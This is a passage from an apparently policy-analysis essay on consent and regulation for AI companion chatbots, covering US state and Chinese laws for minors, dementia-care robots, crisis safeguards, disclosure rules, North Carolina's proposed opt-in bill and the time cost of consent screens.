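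The act bars a chatbot from using personal or health details that a minor gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago, and the same think tank has a good example of how this could backfire. In the example, which *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts, a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts the next, and the chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier detail to warn her. A safety exception, like the one in California's memory rule, would solve this.

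Requiring a parent's permission suits young children better than teenagers. Chinese parents can see summaries of how their child uses a companion, but a fifteen-year-old who is working out whether he is gay may be talking to a chatbot because he can't tell his parents. Adam's Law makes some allowance for this. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company may alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, but only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child. The company often won't know what the parents are like, so the law sensibly lets it connect the child to a crisis line instead.

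None of the three has anything like the research rule on assent. California comes closest, because it requires disclosures that a child could understand, and from 2028 companies must have tested the safety features with children to see whether they can find and use them. But a sixteen-year-old in California will need a parent to turn on a chatbot's long-term memory, although in England she could consent to an operation herself.

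Adam's Law also repeals California's existing protections for users a company knows are minors, such as the reminder every three hours. As written, the repeal seems to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacements start.

### What age checks cost adults

Under both American laws, adults may get the child's version of a chatbot if the company hasn't established their age. If Wren's maker chose not to check ages in California, Marta would get a companion that forgot her between sessions, stopped after an hour and limited her to two hours a day. In New York, Wren couldn't tell her it was fond of her until the company had determined she was an adult.

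For people who use an app, the age check may take no effort. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operating systems in California must collect a user's age when she sets up an account, and tell the app whether she is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. Someone using a web browser will probably have to do more. The state's proposed regulations allow companies to analyse her face, check her government identification, or use cryptography to confirm that she is an adult without learning anything else about her, but they don't allow companies to rely on the age she states.

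New York requires companies to offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

Opponents say this doesn't solve the problem. NetChoice, a trade association, sued Vermont in November 2026 over a law on designing websites for minors, arguing that age checks will push websites to collect sensitive information from all their users (Sugue (2026), *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). It has also sued New York on free-speech grounds over an earlier social media law, the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson (2026), *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The chatbot act borrows its age-checking methods from that law, but has its own standards to use if that law's rules aren't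 in force.

NetChoice has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its point about privacy is stronger for companion chatbots than for most websites. People tell companions things they tell nobody else, and many would hate to show the same company their face or passport first, even if it promised to delete the scan. An age range from the user's phone, or a proof that reveals only that the user is an adult, would therefore be much better than a face scan. Keeping children away from romantic companions would justify that small loss of privacy.

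### Companion robots in dementia care

Some care homes give companion robots to people with dementia. Perhaps the best known is Paro, a furry robotic seal that moves, makes noises and responds to stroking. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) reports a trial with 415 residents of 28 Australian care homes. Depending on the home, residents got either Paro, a Paro with its robotic features switched off, or their usual care. Those with a seal spent 15 minutes with it three times a week for ten weeks.

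In video recordings, residents with Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care. But Paro did better than the switched-off seal only at holding residents' attention, and the groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having something soft to hold.

Since Paro also carries little risk, consent is fairly simple. Ruth's daughter can give the home permission to offer it, and Ruth can accept or refuse each time by stroking the seal or pushing it away. If she pushes it away, the staff should remove it, even if her daughter is sure it helps Ruth.

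A device that talks is harder to refuse. New York State's Office for the Aging has supplied hundreds of older people with ElliQ, a tabletop companion that starts conversations on its own. If ElliQ spoke to Ruth, she might not know where the voice was coming from, and she might answer out of politeness. Her words would also go to a company, and her daughter would have to decide for her whether to allow that.

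There is little good evidence on chatbots for people with dementia. The closest precedent is probably simulated presence therapy, in which carers play recordings of a relative to calm someone who is distressed. A Cochrane review by Abraha and colleagues (2017), *Simulated presence therapy for dementia*, found only three trials, with 144 participants in total, and couldn't draw a conclusion.

A company could now replace the recording with a simulation of Ruth's late husband that answers her. An early draft of China's rules would have barred companies from simulating the relatives of elderly users, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. Latham & Watkins' summary of the final version mentions no such ban, only duties to give elderly users guidance, clear warnings and prompt help. When the rules came out, a Chinese official acknowledged that human-like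 AI has benefits in elderly care (CGTN, 2026).

### Whether to correct a comforting false belief

Suppose Ruth thinks the robot seal Paro is a cat she owned in the 1970s. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that robots that seem to care about old people rely on deceiving them, and that the deception is wrong even if it makes them happier. On their view, a person's life goes worse if she is badly mistaken about who or what loves her.

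But nobody told Ruth that Paro was a cat. If a nurse corrects her, she may be upset for an hour and then forget why, and the nurse could upset her the same way again tomorrow. Day and colleagues (2011) interviewed people with dementia for *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?* and found that they accepted lies told in their best interests. The people interviewed were well enough to discuss the question, so their answers are a reasonable guide to what Ruth might have said a few years ago, but not to how she would feel now.

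It seems fine to leave Ruth's belief alone as long as it comforts her and doesn't lead her to do anything harmful, such as saving her dinner for the cat. If she asks outright whether Paro is real, she should get a gentle but truthful answer. Nobody should use the belief to manage her, for example by telling her that the cat will be sad unless she has a bath.

The duplicate of her husband is different because it would keep adding to what she believes. It might tell Ruth that he will be home soon, as Anna's deadbot did with Sam, and she might wait at the door. A company could try to block such statements, but almost anything the duplicate said in his voice would imply that he was alive. If Ruth had asked for it while she was well, knowing how confused she might become, trying it with a carer in the room could be justified. Without such a request, her daughter would do better to play an old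 recording.

### Users in acute crisis

Some people lose the ability to decide only temporarily. A California bill, AB 1988, covers people who tell a companion chatbot that they intend or want to harm themselves or someone else. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the chatbot would have to respond to the first such message with a warning and a crisis line number. After a second such message within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until an employee or agent of the company had read the conversation and decided what to do.

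The bill applies whether or not the user is competent, which is probably wise, because a company can't assess competence from a few messages. Someone who writes that she wants to die may still be able to make decisions. But the pause could harm her if she has nobody else to talk to, because she would lose the chatbot when she most needs it. How much harm it did would depend heavily on whether the reviewer took two minutes or two hours. She might also learn to leave out the words that trigger the pause. A better design would end the ordinary conversation but keep sending her short messages that help her reach a person.

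Asking users beforehand whom to contact in an emergency would also help. China's rules require companies to collect details of a guardian or emergency contact when someone registers, and to contact that person quickly if the user's life seems to be in danger. Marta could choose her sister while she is calm. It would be better still if she could change her choice later, or name people the company must never call.

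China's rules single out minors and the elderly for special protection. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (roughly, "Precise regulation of human-like AI services"), think this is too simple and want the rules to also account for users' mental condition. They have a point, since a healthy seventy-year-old may need less protection than a thirty-year-old with psychosis. But the company would have to find out who has psychosis by asking people or searching their messages for symptoms, and many users would object more to having their messages searched than to the risk.

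### Calls and messages from someone else's AI

A clinic uses an AI voice agent to call Omar and move his appointment. The clinic accepted the agent's terms of service, which Omar has never seen. Because he never signed up for anything, he can't give consent on a sign-up screen, and his first chance to refuse comes after he has answered the phone. Only rules for the caller can protect him before then.

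The United States has such a rule for calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to get a person's consent before calling her mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and that consent must be written if the call is telemarketing. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the act, so a judge could disagree, though an AI voice seems clearly artificial.

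The consent this rule requires can be minimal. The FCC has long treated giving someone your number as permission to call it, so Omar probably agreed when he filled in a form at the clinic three years ago, though he expected a receptionist to call. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose that they plan to use AI, both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. Omar would then be agreeing to something much closer to the calls he gets.

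The act doesn't help if Omar rings the clinic himself and an AI answers. Uninvited emails are even easier to send, because US law lets companies send commercial email until the recipient opts out. Under that rule, the company that ran Henry's deadbot could probably have kept writing to Simon until he unsubscribed. European law generally requires consent before marketing emails, which is closer to what Simon needed, but a message from a dead father may not count as marketing.

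Messages between friends have the least protection. Suppose Priya writes to her friend Leo about her separation and gets a reply from a digital duplicate he made to keep up with his messages. California's law against deceptive bots covers only attempts to sell something or influence a vote. If the reply carries a label, Priya will know that Leo didn't write it, but by then she has already told a company about her marriage. She has become both an interactant and a data donor without agreeing to either.

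Leo should therefore ask his friends before he lets the duplicate read their messages, which would take a few minutes. Omar's clinic doesn't need to ask him before calling about an appointment. If the AI identifies itself at the start of the call and Omar can ask for a person instead, he has most of what he needs. A call that tries to sell him something or imitates someone he knows should require his specific agreement in advance.

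## Asking every user: what laws require and what an opt-in would cost

Leo needs only a few minutes to ask his friends for consent, because he has perhaps thirty of them and they can call him with questions. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Asking all of them for informed consent would take a great deal of time, mostly the users' own. Legislators have rarely required this, and usually require companies to give notice instead.

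### Laws that require notice

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists about 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 US states in 2026. Far fewer have passed. Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots at the start of September, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

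All twelve laws require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI. Some require the disclosure at the start of a conversation, while others require companies to repeat it or keep it on the screen. Washington also requires companies to stop their chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone, a rule that several other states apply only to conversations with minors. None of the duties that Tobey and colleagues describe depends on an adult's permission. The count of twelve predates Adam's Law, California's new law for minors.

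Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Lawmakers postponed only one part of it. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market got until 2 December to start marking those systems' output, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

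Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that the duty should help people make informed decisions about what a system produces, avoid relying on it too much and trust it to the right degree. Informed consent has much the same aims, but Article 50 doesn't require developers to get the user's agreement.

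The disclosure duty in the guidelines applies to AI companions and robotic pets, and to AI systems that start the conversation themselves. So the duplicate that answered Priya on Leo's behalf should tell her that it is an AI and whom it is writing for. A service like Koko might be exempt, because the duty doesn't cover AI text that a human, as the main party to the conversation, has properly reviewed and sent. Marta's companion app might be exempt too, since she downloaded something sold as an AI.

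The table compares three enacted laws with a North Carolina bill that would require consent.

| | What the company must tell an adult | When and how often | Does the user have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start, but no more than once a day, then every three hours in a continuing conversation | No |
| California | The chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human | No fixed interval for adults | No |
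| EU, Article 50 | The user is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction | No |
| North Carolina, Senate Bill 963 (not enacted) | Four facts about what the chatbot is | At the start of each new interaction | Yes |

A ten-word notice takes two or three seconds to read, and users don't have to click anything. Someone who asks a chatbot how to boil an egg probably needs no more than that. But a notice that Wren is an AI covers only one of the four things Marta needs to know, and nobody asks her whether she wants to go ahead.

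### What Senate Bill 963 would require

Senator Jim Burgin's bill would require a user's "explicit and informed consent to interact with the chatbot", according to the text in the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026). If Marta lived in North Carolina, this would happen when she opened Wren:

1. The company would show her a statement of fewer than 300 words. It would have to include four facts about what Wren is, such as that it is not human or sentient.
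2. She would have to take a positive step, such as clicking a button marked "I understand".
3. The company would have to confirm that she understood what Wren is and what its limitations are.
4. At her next new interaction, the company would have to do all of this again.

The company would have to keep this request separate from its privacy policy and from every other request for consent. It also couldn't use manipulative design to get users to agree, so it presumably couldn't put a picture of Wren looking hopeful beside the button. Both rules improve on ordinary terms of service, where users accept everything with one tap without authorising anything specific.

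The bill defines a chatbot as any generative AI system that simulates conversation, whatever people use it for. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet would therefore have to give the same consent as someone starting a relationship with an AI companion. The bill would cover companies that earn more than $100,000 a year or that had more than 5,000 monthly US users for at least half of the past year, with exceptions for governments and for non-commercial education and research.

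Marta would learn less from the statement than its length suggests. It need not mention that Wren can't send help, that the company earns more if she stays, or that she may find it hard to stop. The company would, however, have to confirm that she understood Wren's limitations. Under the bill, companies whose chatbots deal substantially with health information would also need a licence and would have to disclose the service's limits and, where relevant, emergency resources.

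The bill also leaves unclear how often the company would have to ask. It defines "conversation" but not "interaction". The UNC School of Government's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), a summary of the bill, takes "interaction" to mean each new session. But if Marta puts her phone down to cook and picks it up forty minutes later, the company would have to guess whether a new session has begun.

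Companies would have a strong reason to guess cautiously. An injured user could sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. If a court counted each missing request as a violation, a user with three conversations a day could claim about $1.1 million for one year. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to show the screen and record the click, but much less reason to care whether users had read the screen.

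The bill also contains a duty of loyalty that doesn't depend on consent. It has not become law, and the last action listed in LegiPlex's *North Carolina Senate Bill S963* (2026) is its referral to a committee on 4 May 2026. Burgin had introduced the same consent process a year earlier in Senate Bill 624, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). LegiList's *AI Chatbots* (2025) lists that bill's last action as its referral to the Senate's rules committee on 26 March 2025.

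### How long people would spend reading

In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), the psychologist Marc Brysbaert reviewed 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 300-word statement takes about 75 seconds to read. Someone who starts three conversations a day and reads it each time would spend about 225 seconds a day on it, or about 23 hours a year.

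If OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users all did this, they would spend about 27 billion hours a year, roughly as long as 14 million full-time workers spend at their jobs. This estimate assumes that every user starts three conversations a day, reads at the same speed in their own language, and reads every word each time. It also assumes that every government copies North Carolina, whose law would protect only people in that state.

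The assumption about use is certainly too high, because a weekly user may open ChatGPT only on Sundays. The length may be too high as well, since 300 words is a limit and not a target. The four required facts fit into 41 words:

> You are talking to a computer program. It is not human, human-like or sentient. It mimics conversation using statistics drawn from text that people wrote. It can't feel emotions such as love or lust, and it has no preferences or feelings.

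(Whether a company should tell people that a chatbot isn't sentient is a separate problem.) The next table shows how much the total depends on length and frequency.

| What people read, and how often | Time per person per year | Total for 1.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 300 words, three times a day | 23 hours | 27 billion hours |
| 41 words, three times a day | 3 hours | 3.7 billion hours |
| 300 words, once a week | 65 minutes | 1.3 billion hours |
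| 300 words, four times a year | 5 minutes | 100 million hours |

The same 75 seconds would be a much heavier burden in some conversations than in others. It would add about 2% to Marta's hour with Wren but take longer than an entire conversation about eggs. Someone using a voice assistant would have to listen for about two minutes, because speech is slower than reading. The bill's consent rules also have no exception for emergencies, so someone who opened a chatbot because she wanted to die would have to get through the statement before she could say so.

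### Terms, policies and banners that people don't read

The biggest assumption is that people would read the statement at all. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need about 201 hours to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year. That is almost nine times as long as reading three 300-word statements a day would take. In practice, people spend very little time on privacy policies because hardly anyone reads them.

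For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read what they agree to by asking 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters took a shortcut that skipped the privacy policy. On average, the students spent 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment.

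People often don't read consent forms carefully, even when the stakes are high. *Inform the uninformed* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which 69% of patients about to have surgery signed the consent form without reading it carefully. In another study it cites, 65% of people spent less than 30 seconds on an online research consent form of more than 800 words. In a third, over a quarter of participants in medical research thought they had to sign to get treatment, although the form listed alternatives.

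Supporters of Senate Bill 963 could fairly reply that its statement is much shorter than any of these. If people skip terms of service because they are long, they might be more likely to read 300 words, and more likely still to read 41. But they would see the same words repeatedly. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different versions of a consent request to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. They concluded that even people who cared about privacy had learned from software licences to click "accept" on anything that looked like one.

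Repetition may dull people's attention very quickly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that, though it fell less when the warning's appearance changed. After two weeks of three conversations a day, Marta would have seen North Carolina's statement 42 times.

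If everybody clicked through each request in two seconds, three requests a day would take each person only about 37 minutes a year. But after a year the company would have collected over a thousand clicks from Marta without learning whether she understood any of the requests.

Another problem is that the company seeking consent usually designs the request, as it does with cookie banners. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues examined banners on 680 popular British websites and found that fewer than 12% met what they considered the minimum legal requirements. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the option to refuse from the first screen raised the rate of consent by 22 or 23 percentage points. The bill would prohibit this kind of design, but European law was already supposed to prohibit it, so the rule would need enforcement.

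In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting people set their cookie preferences once in their browsers, and barring websites from asking again for six months after a refusal. A similar rule would suit chatbots, so that someone who refuses to let one message her first isn't asked again the next day.

Frequent requests do give Marta more chances to say no, and the delay they cause might help someone who has deleted an app three times and is about to open it again at midnight. But a delay can help that person without a consent statement, and people who want the delay could switch it on themselves, so the man with the spreadsheet would never have to see it.

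### Matching the request to the risk

Medicine already varies how it asks. A patient who holds out his arm for a blood pressure test has consented well enough, while a surgeon gets his signature. A similar scheme for chatbots might look like this:

| Use | What the company would do | What it would cost the person |
|---|---|---|
| A question about spreadsheets, or a chat with customer service | Give notice in one line | A few seconds |
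| A companion, or regular emotional support from a general chatbot | Explain the limits, commercial aims and long-term risks, then ask for an opt-in | About two minutes, once |
| A test of different personalities on the user | Ask separately, and carry on without the test if she refuses | About a minute for each kind of test |
| A simulation of someone the person knew | Ask before the first message, in the company's own voice, and check that she understands | Several minutes, once, with silence counting as a refusal |

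This would take far less of users' time than asking everybody every time. Pew's figures for US adults suggest that roughly a fifth of chatbot users turn to them for emotional support or advice, which would put them in the second row. If the same share of OpenAI's users spent two minutes each, the total would be about 8 million hours, less than a thousandth of 27 billion. The share may well differ in other countries, but only a very large difference would change the conclusion.

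The difficulty is deciding which row a conversation belongs in. Companies would have a reason to choose the cheapest row, and could sell a companion as a "productivity partner" to justify that choice. California's test, which looks at what a chatbot can do, would make such mislabeling harder than a test of its stated purpose would. Regulators would still have to check some of the companies' decisions.

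A conversation with a general chatbot can also move from one row to another, as when the man with the spreadsheet starts to write about his divorce. The company needs software that checks for personal topics to detect this. OpenAI and MIT's study of ChatGPT users shows that this is feasible, but some users would dislike it even if no person read their messages. The company could reduce the intrusion by running the check within the conversation and keeping no record of the topic. It should also wait until he pauses or comes back the next day to ask for his consent.

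Mistakes would be common, but a needless request takes only two minutes of a user's time, while failing to ask may leave him confiding in a chatbot for months on the assumption that his messages have the same legal protection as what he tells a therapist. It therefore seems better to ask fairly readily the first time and to be much slower to ask again.

### Asking again after a change

Another part of Senate Bill 963 would sensibly require a company that materially changes its terms of service to tell users clearly and get their consent again. If the same rule applied to the conversation itself, Marta would be asked again only if Wren's model, personality or owner changed.

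Companies would probably describe most changes as minor, and many would be right. To check whether a change is minor, a company could let a few hundred users who had agreed to such tests try the new version and ask whether they would want a choice about it. It should compare the new version with the one Marta agreed to rather than last week's, because twenty small updates could turn Wren into something quite different without the company ever asking for her consent.

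A change in how Marta uses Wren could also justify asking her again. If she agreed when she used it for ten minutes a day and now spends an hour on it every night, her original consent covers her present use less well. The company already has these figures because it needs them to run the service. Asking again when use rises would put most of the burden on the people with most at stake, but heavy use isn't necessarily harmful, and people who spread their conversations over several apps might be missed. Asking every user twice a year would therefore still be useful as a backstop.

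Asking questions first could shorten the request. The company could ask Marta what would happen if she told Wren that she was in danger, and show her the statement only if she answered incorrectly. Suppose the questions take 15 seconds, 70% of people answer them correctly, and the others then read for 75 seconds. The request would take about 38 seconds on average, half as long as making everyone read the statement, and the company would have some evidence that people understood it.

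Research gives this idea some support. Xiao and colleagues report that testing people's knowledge before they sign is one intervention that has worked, but they cite two reviews of more than 70 studies that suggest simpler forms and interactive features have had limited effects. Those studies dealt mostly with people deciding whether to join research, who may be more patient than people opening an app.

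### A chatbot that explains the form

A researcher who goes through the consent form with a participant and answers questions probably does better than any of this, but no company could employ enough people to do that for a billion users. Xiao and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could take the researcher's place. They recruited 238 Americans online for what seemed to be a survey on problematic social media use. Half read an ordinary consent form, and the other half went through the same text section by section with a chatbot called Rumi, which invited questions.

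To measure attention, the researchers hid two odd phrases in the form, one about a video with an orange cat and the other about a blue background. Afterwards they asked participants which colours they had seen. They also tested whether participants could apply the information in the form, for example by choosing what to do if they wanted to withdraw.

| | Form | Rumi |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1.24 minutes | 7.75 minutes |
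| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 46% | 61% |
| Colour score, out of 2 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Trust that the researchers would handle data properly, out of 7 | 4.92 | 5.60 |

Rumi clearly helped, but many people still missed a lot. Only 26 of the 238 recalled both colours, and Rumi's group got almost four in ten comprehension questions wrong. Rumi's group also spent six times as long on the form, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time. They were no less satisfied with the time they had spent, but the researchers paid them extra for it, and Marta wouldn't be paid for hers.

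Having a 7.75-minute consent conversation before each of three daily chats would take a user about 141 hours a year, which is far too much. Having it once per person would take 1.2 billion people about 155 million hours in total. A one-time conversation seems reasonable if it is required only of people starting to use a companion or something riskier.

Rumi's technology is now outdated. Its designers worried that a fully generative model would invent answers, so Rumi chose from more than 200 prepared questions and answers, with variations that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had checked by hand. Participants asked 449 questions, and Rumi answered 389. A current model could answer a far wider range and explain the form in simpler words or another language.

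Later work suggests that language models can at least write good explanations. Decker and colleagues (2023) compared how ChatGPT and surgeons described the risks, benefits and alternatives of six common operations in writing, and rated ChatGPT's descriptions more complete and accurate overall. They did not test whether patients understood those descriptions better.

In *Augmenting research consent*, Allen, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) considered whether language models should seek consent for clinical research. They said nobody had yet tried this with a true generative model. They thought a model could answer each participant's questions, ask participants to explain the study back and give them as much time as they wanted. But nobody can approve every answer in advance, and a model might leave out a risk because the participant never asked about it.

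They suggest putting the model inside a system that shows every required fact at least once, so that people use the conversation only to explore those facts. The model could check its answers against approved documents, and the researchers would stay responsible for any mistakes. This would work well for Wren, where the company could write the fixed text and the model could explain what a waiting-list trial is or why advertising might affect what Wren recommends.

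### When the company's AI asks for consent

A clinician who recommends an operation may have an interest in performing it, but a companion company would control every word of its explainer and gain a customer each time someone consented. Allen and colleagues point out that a drug company could similarly program a model to nudge people into its trial. Telling people that the explainer is an AI wouldn't solve this, because manipulation doesn't always require deception. Allen and colleagues cite critics who want to ban language models from seeking research consent for this reason.

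The Rumi experiment gives some grounds for concern. People who talked to Rumi trusted the researchers more, although both groups had the same researchers and the same form. Some of the extra trust may have come from understanding the study better, which would be a good reason for it. But participants also commented on how friendly Rumi was, and a company could use friendliness to win trust it hadn't earned. Xiao and colleagues warn against personalising an explainer in ways that nudge people to take part.

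Allen and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that a model should be neither more nor less persuasive than a human seeking the same consent. This is hard to apply to companions, since no human normally seeks consent for them, but a plain written statement could serve as the comparison. The company could tell new users about the test, give some the statement and others the explainer, and then compare how many accept and how many can answer questions about the risks. If users given the explainer accept more often but answer no better, the explainer is probably promoting the product.

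Understanding the risks can also lead people to refuse. If Rumi's successors taught users that Wren might be hard to give up, some would decide against using it, and the company would lose money. So the company shouldn't judge the explainer by how many people sign up, or base its designers' bonuses on that number. An outside auditor could read a sample of the transcripts, with users' permission. Conversations with human researchers are harder to check this way because they usually leave no record.

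Wren shouldn't do the explaining, for the same reason it shouldn't ask for Marta's consent. A separate explainer with no name, no personality and no access to her past chats would have less information about what might persuade her. She could also ask an AI assistant from another company to read the statement and point out anything worrying. That company might have a rival companion to sell, but it would have no reason to hide Wren's faults.

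Some AI assistants can also click buttons on websites for their users. If Marta's assistant clicked "I understand" for her, Wren's maker could have a valid-looking record of her consent to a statement she had never seen. The assistant can help her read the statement, but it should leave the decision and the click to her.

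## Protecting users without relying on their consent

Suppose Marta reads the statement and clicks the button herself. A year later, her two closest friends have moved away, and she talks to Wren for three hours a day, sleeps badly and rarely sees anyone. If she complains, Wren's maker can show that she passed its test, agreed to start and has confirmed her agreement twice since. On Faden and Beauchamp's account of consent, she shares responsibility for the outcome, and better company records make it look more like her own doing.

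Critics object that relying on users' consent puts responsibility on the person least able to judge the risk. A user who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day knows only her own case, while the company can see what happened to other users who did the same. The company can also redesign the chatbot, whereas the user can only use it less or leave.

### O'Neill on what consent can't justify

The philosopher Onora O'Neill points out in *Some limits of informed consent* that some protections have to be the same for everybody. Nobody can adjust the purity of tap water for each household, so consent is useless for choosing a water standard. Wren is partly like this, because Marta can change its settings but can't negotiate how the company trains the model that all its users share.

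O'Neill argues that people consent to an act under a description, so their consent doesn't extend to its consequences. Someone who doesn't know about an effect of the act hasn't consented to that effect, even if experts know about it. At Alder Hey Hospital in England, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and objected when they learned that this had included organs. O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right, even though organs consist of tissue.

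Marta agreed to talk to a companion, not to become isolated, but she did accept the risk of ending up lonelier, because the company warned her about it and she wrote this in her test. O'Neill's argument applies better to effects that the company hid or that nobody has discovered yet.

O'Neill still thinks consent is important, because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. She would give people a limited amount of accurate information, easy ways to get more, and the freedom to change their minds, which together amount to a veto. She doesn't think the value of consent comes from protecting autonomy, since it protects timid and conventional choices just as well as autonomous ones. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* accepts her criticism of the autonomy view but finds her more modest alternative inadequate. Even on her account, consent isn't always sufficient,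 and we may still object to an unnecessarily risky treatment that the patient has agreed to.

### The legal critics of digital consent

Lawyers have made a related case about personal data, one of the areas that Pozen and Levinson (2026) examine in their work on a "crisis of consent". Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, starts from the power of consent to make a wrongful act permissible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

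1. Consent deserves this power only if people are informed, free from coercion and undue manipulation, and able to weigh the costs and benefits.
2. People can rarely weigh them where data is concerned, because the benefit is immediate while the harm is distant and hard to predict.
3. Shorter notices and opt-in buttons don't solve this. The subject is too complex to simplify accurately, and thousands of organisations would have to ask.
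4. A recorded click nevertheless makes companies feel more entitled to use the data.

A stricter consent procedure can leave people worse off. Solove, who has studied privacy for decades, admits that his own decisions about data are wild guesses. He writes on the TeachPrivacy blog that to judge the risk properly, he would have to question an organisation's engineers and review its algorithms and security measures, among many other things.

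He limits the argument to privacy, and only some of it applies to companions. Marta does benefit immediately, and any isolation would come later. But she has one companion, not thousands, so she could reasonably spend ten minutes on the decision.

In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog describe three kinds of defective consent: unwitting, coerced and incapacitated. They think digital consent is most valid when people choose infrequently, can vividly imagine the possible harm and have reason to take the choice seriously. Starting to use a companion is an infrequent choice, but the harm is hard to picture. Before she had ever talked to Wren, Marta would have had to imagine that a year later she would prefer Wren to a phone call from a friend.

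Ella Corren argues that regulators should count the work of consenting as a burden, much as they count the burden of regulation on companies. If the burden is high, she argues, companies are probably too powerful and regulators have probably done too little. The 23 hours a year that someone might spend reading North Carolina's proposed statement would be an example of this burden.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer, in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, agree with the critics that current consent mechanisms are a sham, but object that most arguments about these mechanisms leave out plausible ways to improve them. Their objection is reasonable, since the Rumi experiment improved people's understanding of a consent form. But even if Marta understood a form perfectly, she wouldn't learn from it about a risk that only the company's records reveal.

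Solove doesn't want to abolish consent either, because officials would then have to rule on almost every use of data, including uses people want. Under his proposal, doubtful consent would give companies only weak permission, which would lapse if the companies thwarted people's reasonable expectations or exposed them to unreasonable risk. He would also impose a duty of loyalty.

### A duty of loyalty

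A duty of loyalty requires a company to put its users' interests before its own, much as a lawyer must with clients. Senate Bill 963, the North Carolina bill that contains the opt-in, would forbid companies from designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. If a chatbot offers companionship or emotional support, the company would also need "reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence". It would have to put users' psychological well-being ahead of keeping them engaged.

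Wren's maker could then no longer treat Marta's three hours simply as a success. It might stop the evening notification that brings her back, stop offering her paid voice calls, and ask whether she wants help cutting down. If she replied that Wren was keeping her going through a bad year and that she had joined a choir, a loyal company could reasonably leave her alone.

This flexibility also makes the bill vague. It doesn't define emotional dependence, and it defines best interests only as the interests affected when a user entrusts a company with data, labour or attention. Companies, and eventually courts, would have to decide whether Marta is dependent or just lonely. But users couldn't waive their right to sue, so Marta couldn't give up this protection by accepting Wren's terms of service.

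### Licences and lawsuits

To hold the health-information licence that Senate Bill 963 would require, a company would have to show in peer-reviewed, controlled trials that its chatbot works, and compare it with human experts. It would also need insurance, a yearly outside audit and quarterly performance reports.

Wren might need a licence, because the bill counts mental health as health information and Marta talks about her sleep and mood most nights. But a month-long trial with a few minutes of conversation a day, like those run so far, would provide very little evidence about the effects of talking for three hours a day for a year. The quarterly reports could be more useful if they covered the heaviest users separately.

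Licensing seems better suited to therapy chatbots than to AI companions. Regulators can compare a therapy chatbot with a therapist, but there is no obvious human expert to compare with Marta's companion. The bill also calls for real-world performance data, which a company can't collect until people use its product. Regulators could solve this by granting the company a provisional licence to serve a few hundred closely monitored users, who would have to agree to take part.

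Product liability applies after the harm has happened. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026), who work for consumer, privacy and children's groups, wrote the *People-First Chatbot Bill* as a model for legislators. It would treat a chatbot as a product and make the company liable for any injury the chatbot caused a user, even if the company had taken all reasonable care.

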